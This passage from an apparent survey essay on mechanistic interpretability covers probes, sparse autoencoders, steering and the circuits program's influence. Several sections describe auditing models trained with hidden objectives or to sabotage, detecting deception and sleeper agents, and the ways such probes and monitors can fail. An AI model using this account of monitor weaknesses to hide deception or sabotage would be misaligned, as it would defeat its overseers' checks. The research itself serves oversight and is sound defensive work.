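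Marks and others (2025) studied the broader task of auditing a model that its developers had deliberately given a hidden objective. Such an audit can combine many sources of evidence, such as questioning the model, examining its training data and studying its activations, so it doesn't depend on linear directions. Superposition becomes relevant if the auditors use a sparse autoencoder, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions makes sense only if the model stores features in superposition.

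Persona vectors, also from 2025, are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from only a plain-language description of the trait. It automatically collects activations with and without the trait and takes the difference in means, as with smile vectors and contrastive activation addition. The main advance is automating the examples. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, and can subtract a multiple of it if fine-tuning has shifted the model's character in an unwanted way.

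Monitoring a single trait requires only a direction, but combining traits also requires that their vectors add without distorting one another. According to the textbook, a later study used the same procedure to make ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found that they could be combined by arithmetic. Superposition would be a source of side effects here, as it is for steering in general.

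### Use in developers' own assessments

By 2026, Anthropic was including evidence from activations in its assessments of new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of its methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. The labels for its features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour.

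Using a dictionary of features to look for deception draws more on the circuits program than any of the probes do. A probe can detect only the concept its maker chose, whereas a dictionary may include features that nobody thought to look for. Superposition is the rationale for making the dictionary so large. Estimating a feature's influence is a step toward explaining the computation, but it doesn't identify a circuit. The feature labels are also interpretations, and a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" might respond just as well to stories about manipulation.

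Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 devotes about five of the roughly 40 pages in its alignment assessment to "white-box analyses of model internals". These analyses appear in the part on the assessment's reliability. The card's summary bases its main alignment findings on an automated audit of the model's behaviour and on monitoring of its use inside the company. This placement suggests that evidence from activations is used to check behavioural tests rather than replace them.

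*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a broader test of such audits, using Anthropic's production methods on five models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result applies only to overt sabotage. Because the test assessed the whole audit, it is weak evidence for reading directions in particular. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists alignment audits, internal monitoring and security controls among the company's safeguards.

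### The shortage of labels

The usual way to train a deception probe requires someone to label which examples are deceptive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as distinct from what people know or think the model knows. Labels would be especially hard to get for a system that knows things people don't.

One answer is to build a model with a known trigger or objective, so that the developers know when it misbehaves. *Probes catch sleeper agents* cites encouraging work on "quirky" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes could still recover the correct answer from the models' activations. But a model built this way may differ from one that developed the same behaviour on its own.

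Some researchers have proposed another answer, "coup probes" trained on human-written examples of the dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to seize power. Anthropic's two-text detector used only a general contrast between helpful and unhelpful, and the researchers thought this might generalise better if it worked on naturally deceptive models at all. Neither approach shows that reading about misconduct produces the same activations as planning it. Persona vectors raise a similar doubt, because a model that acts out a trait on request may not represent it the same way as one that acquired it by accident.

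### Correlates and causal use

Even with good labels, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception. The "Banana" and Alice results came from unsupervised methods. A probe trained on correct answers worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. But labels help only to the extent that the examples separate the intended concept from whatever tends to occur with it. In the diamond example, the probe can still learn how the footage looks even though every label is correct.

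To check that a probe detects the intended concept rather than something that often occurs with it, researchers can test it on cases where only one of the two is present. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using modified prompts for this. Anthropic's researchers compared coding questions with other questions, and the sleeper agent with an ordinary model. Such tests can rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers have thought of.

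Naseem repeats the usual caution that a model may not use the information a probe reads. A direction that reliably accompanies deception would still be worth monitoring, just as a barometer helps to predict storms without causing them. But if the association depends on a pattern peculiar to the model's training data, it may disappear in a new setting, and the probe's output wouldn't show the change.

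If erasing the direction changed the behaviour, there would be more reason to trust the probe, but the hidden-trigger study only read activations. Adding the direction is a weaker test than erasing it, because a large enough push along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### Concepts that don't follow a direction

The last objection is that "deceptive" or "has another goal" may not correspond to a direction at all. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a person thinks of a diamond as inside or outside a vault, while the predictor records what is at each position in space. If the predictor has a separate "diamond is here" feature for each position, a linear probe can add up the features for positions inside the vault. But if it stores the diamond's position along a line as a single number, and the vault runs from 2 to 4, then the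 diamond is inside at 3 and outside at 1 and 5. A linear probe of that number has only one cutoff, so it can't separate inside from outside.

The predictor would represent the diamond's exact location, but the linear probe would fail to find it. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't representing a hidden goal. A nonlinear probe could recover the answer in this example, and Burns and colleagues note that their method can use one. But a more flexible probe can also compute things the model hasn't computed, so it requires stricter controls.

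Researchers could instead look for a better description of the concept, as Nanda and colleagues did when they relabelled Othello discs as "mine" and "yours". They were able to check the new labels against the rules of the game. Researchers can make a comparable check for a hidden goal only in models whose goal they chose.

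## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler directions

Unlike steering vectors and probes, sparse autoencoders depend on superposition, so they are the best test of whether the idea has improved the tools. If superposition describes real models well, an autoencoder should find useful directions without labeled examples. In 2025, several groups compared autoencoders with simpler ways of choosing a direction.

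### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature in a list much longer than $x$ itself:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i) .$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The directions $d_i$ form the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

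$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises descriptions that use many strong features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the length of $d_i$ in the second term, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same activation in many ways. Suppose a two-dimensional space has three feature directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction. Because the three directions add up to zero, it is also three times the first plus one each of the others. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the description with one feature.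 An encoder whose weights equal the three directions computes that description in one step. The activation's dot products with the directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss for a strength of $f$ in this example is $(2 - f)^2 + 0.2f$, which is lowest at $f = 1.9$ instead of 2.

If a model stores its features in superposition, the sparsest accurate description of an activation may well use the model's own features. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. But about 65% of the dictionary's features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so they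 chose its size mainly by training loss.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from labels that a language model had written for the features of Google's published autoencoders, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, another language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense.

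The detection test measured how well each method separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The steering test measured how well each method could add the concept to the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

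| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

ReFT-r1 is the group's own method, which trains one direction per concept to detect and steer at the same time.

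The autoencoder's poor detection score was mostly due to how its feature was chosen. Using the training examples to select the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well without looking inside the model, so the task was fairly easy for any method that had labelled examples.

Better feature selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was also much better at detecting concepts than at steering the model towards them. The difference in means did modestly better than the autoencoder, winning 58.7% of steering comparisons with ties counted as half a win. Both methods were far less effective than prompting the model to include the concept.

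Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' poor performance partly to their labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The autoencoders for the 2B model were also trained on its base version, before instruction tuning. This difference probably mattered little, since the gap in steering was about as large on the 9B model.

### Lenses as an alternative dictionary

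The logit lens offers a ready-made dictionary in which every feature is a word piece. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a steering method. The method converts an activation into word scores, raises the score of a word such as "yoga", and converts the result back with an approximate inverse of the unembedding. The paper compared this method with the tuned lens, autoencoders, probes and steering vectors on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. An intervention counted as successful if the topic appeared in the model's text.

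The two lenses succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping the text close to its normal coherence. Autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activation to get reasonable results. Prompting again did better than all of these methods.

The test suited the lenses because the topics were words or short phrases, and it measured whether the model produced them. But the logit lens had no feature that could, for example, make a model write in French. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' weakness to inaccurate labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" might respond to beans instead, so using it would make the model mention coffee only some of the time.

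Autoencoder directions were somewhat similar to those of probes and steering vectors but nearly perpendicular to those of the lenses, even when all the interventions worked. The researchers suggest that autoencoders capture more about the text the model has already processed, while the lenses capture what it is about to output.

### Autoencoder features as inputs to probes

An autoencoder might also help researchers train better probes. An ordinary probe can use every coordinate of an activation, so if its training examples are few or unreliable, it may learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. A probe that uses only a few of the autoencoder's meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

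Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those features. They then tested whether adding these autoencoder probes to the options would improve results on new data for a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and picks the one that does best on validation data.

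With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary researcher picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful average gain when the group cut the training data to as few as two examples, or when it made one class rare. They did no better than ordinary probes when the group flipped up to half of the labels, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, such as when it was in another language.

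*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a LessWrong post, reports that early results often looked promising to the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, but the gains disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In a 2025 research update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on a safety problem. The team trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It then tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

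An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, though the team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

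Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of data but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks.

The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority and explore other approaches. It kept autoencoders as one tool among others, but speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. Smith and colleagues say their own experiment alone wouldn't have justified the change, and they also cite the probing study, AxBench and a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. These results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the probing study and the update. But the update also cites an experiment by Apollo Research, a separate organisation, in which linear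 probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception.

### Matching features to steps in a computation

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether features match the variables a model computes with, which is closer to the original purpose of reverse-engineering. To answer a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might first find the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. If some features represent the position, copying their values from one question to another should change the answer in a predictable way.

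On a set of school science questions, copying autoencoder features for the position in Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted answer 54% of the time, averaged over layers. Copying ordinary coordinates of the activation did so 63% of the time, and copying directions trained for the purpose did so 76% of the time. On some other tasks, autoencoder features and coordinates performed about equally well.

This is a surprisingly poor result for the autoencoders, because individual coordinates of the residual stream aren't supposed to mean much. They may still mean little individually, because the method can select a large set of coordinates that together encode a variable.

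### Finding concepts nobody chose

All of these tests start with a concept someone has already named. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of autoencoders, accepts that they may be worse at acting on known concepts but argues that their strength is in discovering unknown ones. For instance, an auditor could use them to find an unsuspected property that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could use them to look for an unsuspected predictor of disease.

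Google DeepMind's team found that one of the autoencoder features that best separated its harmful prompts from its harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training its probes. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent score, even though the probe outperformed it.

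The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by training an ordinary probe and looking at which texts from a large general collection activated it most strongly. Autoencoders made these discoveries easier but may not have been necessary. They have also been used to search for a hidden objective in a model, which is a harder task because the auditors don't know what behaviour to collect examples of.

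Researchers have also tried to fix known faults in sparse autoencoders, such as feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for European cities might fail to activate on "Paris" because a "Paris" feature already covers it, and the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Smith and colleagues saw Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the training loss, as a promising sign of progress on absorption.

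Researchers are also trying to improve how features are selected. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov whose title claims that sparse autoencoders are good for steering "if you select the right features". This fits the AxBench finding that features chosen for detection steer badly, since better selection would have to consider how a feature affects the output. Other researchers are trying different ways to build the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses sparse coding.

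### What the weak results imply for superposition

An autoencoder can fail to beat a simple direction even if superposition is real. Training may not find the model's features, the labels may describe them badly, or the concept a researcher cares about may not be one of the model's features. There is evidence for each of these problems. In AxBench, the feature labels caused much of the poor detection. Smith and colleagues suspect that "harmful intent" may depend on many concepts and on the values of whoever labeled the examples.

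The clearest evidence about training comes from artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Since they missed features that certainly existed, an autoencoder's failure to find a feature in a language model is weak evidence that the feature isn't there.

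The comparisons give even less reason to doubt that features are directions. The difference in means and the linear probe rely on that idea too, and the probe's success on unfamiliar jailbreaks supports it for at least one important property.

The results matter for judging superposition's influence because the idea could have improved steering and detection by giving researchers a dictionary of better directions than they could estimate from examples. The autoencoders in these tests didn't do that. Someone building a detector from labelled examples would have done as well or better with a method that doesn't draw on superposition. The idea is more likely to have helped with discovery, but the evidence for that is mostly individual cases.

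### Circuits and the reliability of steering

Circuit analysis could also help by explaining why steering works on some models and fails on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and traced many failures to assumptions about the models' internal mechanisms.

One of the methods, the function vector, assumes that a few attention heads are responsible for how a model performs a task. A researcher shows the model examples of the task, such as naming capitals, and adds together the average outputs of those heads. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream should make the model perform the task without examples. Da Silva and colleagues trace the assumption to a 2022 paper by Olsson and others, who worked on the circuits program at Anthropic.

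With the default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the models' five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching for the best number of heads and the best strength raised this to 52%. The assumption that only a few heads are important was wrong for the capitals task in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512.

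Another method, DoLa, builds on the logit lens. It compares the model's final word probabilities with those at an earlier layer, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On one measure of truthfulness, it helped two of ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse. The lens showed that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to jump at the same layer. This is a likely reason for the poor results, because it meant the earlier layer gave little information about which answer was right.

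Circuit analysis can also show what successful methods have in common. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. It found that vectors obtained by different methods, when added at the same layer, act through interchangeable circuits that overlap by roughly 90% or more. But the steering methods came first, so this finding is not evidence that their inventors needed circuit analysis.

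## Whether the ideas would have emerged anyway

Researchers could develop the first steering methods without finding the circuits those methods act through. It is harder to settle whether they needed the circuits program's ideas, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the program. Sociologists of science usually approach such questions by looking for other people who had the same idea independently.

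### Multiple discovery

A multiple discovery is one that several people make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) drew on a list of 148 such cases. According to Kelly (2010), the cases date from 1420 to 1901, and in one of them at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

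Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) made the claim general. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the cases that need a special explanation are singletons, which only one person seems to have made. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's arguments was that scientists worry so much about priority because they know someone else may get there first. A singleton is then a discovery that others were also working towards until they heard it had been made.

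Merton's claim is difficult to test because researchers who abandon a project after being beaten to a result leave little evidence. Clancy also points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples show only that they are possible, not that they are common. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A database of protein structures gives a similar figure, 2.9%.

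If a researcher abandons an idea and there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that it remains unpublished after 20 years is 54% to 67%. Important ideas attract more people, and at 10% a year that chance falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main ideas of science are fairly likely to be found by someone else, unlike the details. The discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

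Deciding what counts as the same discovery is also difficult. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a list of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. A participant in the online discussion *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* considers Edison a strong candidate for someone who changed history, because he solved many problems at once and built a lighting system he could sell. Edison was one of two dozen inventors if the discovery is a glowing filament, but possibly the only one if it is a practical lighting system.

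Two ideas can also look identical because people describe both in later terms. To a reader who knows about sparse autoencoders, the word senses that Arora and colleagues described in 2016 look much like the mixed neurons of the 2020 circuits essay. A fair estimate has to account for what the earlier version lacked and how hard it would have been to add.

### How long each idea might have taken

The last column of this table estimates how much later each idea would have reached people who study language models if the circuits program had never begun and its researchers had worked outside interpretability. The ranges are the author's judgement, not published measurements.

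| Idea | Nearest independent version | What it lacked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations as words | nostalgebraist and Geva and colleagues, 2020 | Nothing essential | None |
| Features as directions | Mikolov and colleagues, 2013, and later work on images | A general claim about the layers of deep networks | None to 1 year |
| Residual stream as a channel | Dong and colleagues, March 2021 | Any attempt to find out what particular paths do | 1 to 3 years |
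| Superposition | Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Neurons, and an account of when training produces superposition | 2 to 7 years |

The vocabulary reading is the easiest case to judge. Both of the 2020 versions would exist without the program, because neither drew on it. The same can't be said of later refinements such as the Jacobian lens, which came from Anthropic in 2026 and might not exist yet without the program.

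The idea that features are directions was also well established before 2020. People building steering and detection tools needed a direction for one concept at a time, not a theory of all features. They could have taken the idea from older work, and even Turner's group, which cited the program for it, had other sources. The allowance of up to a year is there because people may have tried directions sooner as a result of the program's confident wording.

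The equations for the residual stream were already in print, so without the circuits program only their use to trace messages between components would have been delayed. Language researchers were close to this step, having described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour by 2019. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the induction head work with going further by interpreting how pairs of heads interact. With the mathematics published and several groups studying heads, a 20% to 50% chance each year that someone else would take this step seems reasonable, which gives a median wait of about one to three years. The name "residual stream" might never have appeared, but the early steering papers could have used "hidden states" instead.

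Superposition has the widest range because its parts were available before the explanation was. Besides the work on word senses, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2020 paper by Mu and Andreas that, like that year's circuits essay, observed neurons responding to unrelated concepts. They also list seven papers from 2018 to 2023 as evidence of a long-standing interest in sparse codes in language research. Someone would probably have tried sparse coding on a language model's activations before long.

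The theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* would have been harder to replace. Training a tiny network on artificial data doesn't look like an important project in advance, so the work fits Clancy's description of a fragile discovery. Several laboratories quickly reproduced parts of it, which shows that they had the skills, but not that they were about to ask the question. If the chance of an independent version was between 10% and 30% a year, the median wait would have been about two to seven years. At 10%, there would be roughly a two-thirds chance that nobody would have published one by late 2026, four years after the paper appeared.

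These annual rates may be too high. They are based on the assumption that about as many people would have studied the insides of language models without the program, but the program attracted some of those people. Still, language models became so prominent after 2022 that interest in how they work would have grown anyway.

The wave of work on sparse autoencoders that began in 2023 would probably have come later without the 2022 paper, which inspired some of it. That delay would have mattered little to people who build steering vectors and probes, because autoencoders have been more useful for discovery than for those tasks.

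### Putting the ideas together

Dating each idea separately leaves out the work of combining them. In the same online discussion, a participant argues that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had an unusual ability to open a subfield and largely complete it in one go, which usually takes roughly 5 to 10 people 5 to 20 years. Between 2020 and 2022, the circuits program combined ideas from image classifiers, word vectors and the mathematics of residual networks, though it completed nothing comparable to Shannon's work.

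Together, the three ideas lead to a research plan that none of them provides alone. If all layers share one space, features are directions in it, and there are more features than dimensions, then a large enough dictionary of directions should describe what the model represents at any point. Researchers could then hope to explain the weights in terms of the features they connect. No other group was clearly close to this whole plan by 2022. Without the circuits program, the plan could hardly have come together before superposition, its slowest part, so it would probably have been delayed at least as long.

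The vocabulary is still informal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Informal terms are easier to adopt, but people can also more easily use them to mean different things, as researchers have done with "linear representation".

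Popular histories now tend to treat these ideas as a single discovery. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten says the field's first big breakthrough came in 2023, when researchers found that models represent concepts with combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders attracted wide attention that year, but the idea that combinations of neurons represent concepts was much older. The program's presentation of it evidently reached people the earlier papers had not.

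### Libraries and tutorials

Software can spread a vocabulary to people who never read the papers behind it. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda started, lets users record and change the activations inside a language model. Users get the vector that enters a layer by asking for `resid_pre`, where "resid" stands for the residual stream. Anyone who writes a steering experiment with this library uses the circuits program's description of a transformer, whether or not they cite it.

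An anonymous online guide, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls TransformerLens the "Hello World" of the field. Its course starts with recording activations, then covers sparse autoencoders and ends with steering. Researchers were steering language models before they applied sparse autoencoders to them, but this order gives learners the impression that steering grew out of the circuits program's ideas. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* also introduces the transformer with the 2021 framework.

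Without the program, researchers would still have had software to use. General-purpose deep learning libraries also let them read and edit activations, though with more work, and the guide lists a separate tool, NNsight, for models with over 400 billion parameters. Libraries similar to the program's would probably have appeared within a year or two of the open models that people wanted to study. They would have used different names, and a beginner might have learned about probes and concept erasure before circuits.

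### Recruits and funding

The circuits program also changed who worked on interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community that grew up around it with much of the field's recent growth and with its new popularity. They describe MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, as a key way into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. At many elite universities, student societies discuss mechanistic interpretability and the risk of human extinction over meals. Astral Codex Ten estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the results of 2023.

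Some of this growth would have happened anyway. BlackboxNLP, the language researchers' own workshop, was popular from the start. But many of the newcomers came because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Without the program, they and the charities that funded them would probably have turned to other kinds of safety research rather than to BlackboxNLP.

Because so many recruits came from outside the field, the program mostly added people to interpretability rather than drawing them from older lines of work. Its effect on what they studied is less clearly positive. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up papers after Anthropic published its results on sparse autoencoders in 2023. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the technique before giving it lower priority. Some of that effort could have gone into probes and steering vectors, which required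 fewer resources and had older literatures to build on.

### The published case for and against

The program's researchers have made modest claims to have had these ideas first, but much larger claims about what their work might achieve. In April 2025, Amodei was optimistic that the work could produce the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Like the 2023 paper on representation engineering, their essay argues that complex systems are best studied from the top down. They also doubt that a model can be compressed into an explanation a person can grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might have to fit in a paragraph. If so short an explanation were possible, the model itself could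 presumably be far smaller. Shortening the explanation also means leaving out rare cases, where the danger often lies.

This is a strong argument against explaining an entire model, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour, since a short account of how an induction head continues a pattern doesn't imply that the rest of the model is simple. The point about rare cases applies to both.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also look at the track record and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. In another, a team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but these components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. However, the list of failures also includes saliency maps, the rival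 approach that Olah had distinguished from his own.

They instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. That approach also treats features as directions, so in their essay they are mainly criticizing the program's methods and goals. One could accept their whole argument and still think the program's description of networks was useful, though they would presumably reply that the idea of features as directions didn't originate with the program.

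Defenders outside Anthropic include Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who studies language. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting that Anthropic and the company Goodfire organised. He says the number of success stories is rising fast, although researchers in the field are used to scepticism and outright dismissal. He defends interpretability in general, so his argument offers little evidence of how much of that success the circuits program made possible.

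Google DeepMind's team took a position between these in December 2025. It gave up complete reverse-engineering as its own goal but still wanted others to pursue it as "one bet among many". The team thinks the community's skills, tools and tastes transfer well to other safety problems. Researchers had hoped autoencoders would find cleaner directions for concepts, but the team observes that autoencoders did not beat a simple steering vector at suppressing a model's awareness of being tested.

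Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was blunter about the same example, saying that ambitious reverse-engineering had been basically useless there. His criticism carries some weight because he leads the team and co-wrote the 2021 framework, so he once shared the goal he is criticising. In the same talk, however, he praised autoencoders for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't expected.

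### Concepts that outlast the methods

A brief remark in an appendix to the same DeepMind article is the clearest statement that an idea from the program may outlast its techniques. Replying to the objection that future AI systems might be very different, the team says it is reasonable to prioritise topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, and gives superposition as its example, both in how networks store features and in how they compute with them. The team says this even though it had already cut back its work on autoencoders, the main technique based on superposition. It doesn't offer any evidence for the claim in the appendix.

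*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests another way the ideas could last. It calls for theorists to formalise the core assumptions of mechanistic interpretability and to explain how a network's mechanisms develop during training. Such a theory could give the exact conditions under which features are directions, or replace that idea with a better one. In either case, the program's contribution would be a definite claim for theorists to prove or refute.

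New architectures could also change the role of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a growing effort to build models that are easier to interpret from the start, for example by making most of their weights zero. Another of its examples is SoLU, an activation function that the program's researchers designed to make neurons easier to understand. People who design such models try to reduce superposition. If they succeed, the concept will have been useful even though it describes their models less well. According to the review, analysis of ordinary trained models will probably remain important for now, because companies still deploy systems with conventional designs.

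Some newer tools rely less on the program's concepts. Astral Codex Ten describes activation verbalisers as close to the state of the art. To build one, developers train an AI model to describe another model's activations in plain English, without first choosing a direction or building a dictionary of features. If these tools prove reliable, engineers may be able to monitor a model without thinking about superposition. But the interpreting model is also a black box, and its descriptions are sometimes guesses, so it can't explain how the other model works. The newsletter still calls linear probes a workhorse of the field, and reports that Anthropic used one to measure how often its Mythos model recognised that it was in a test.
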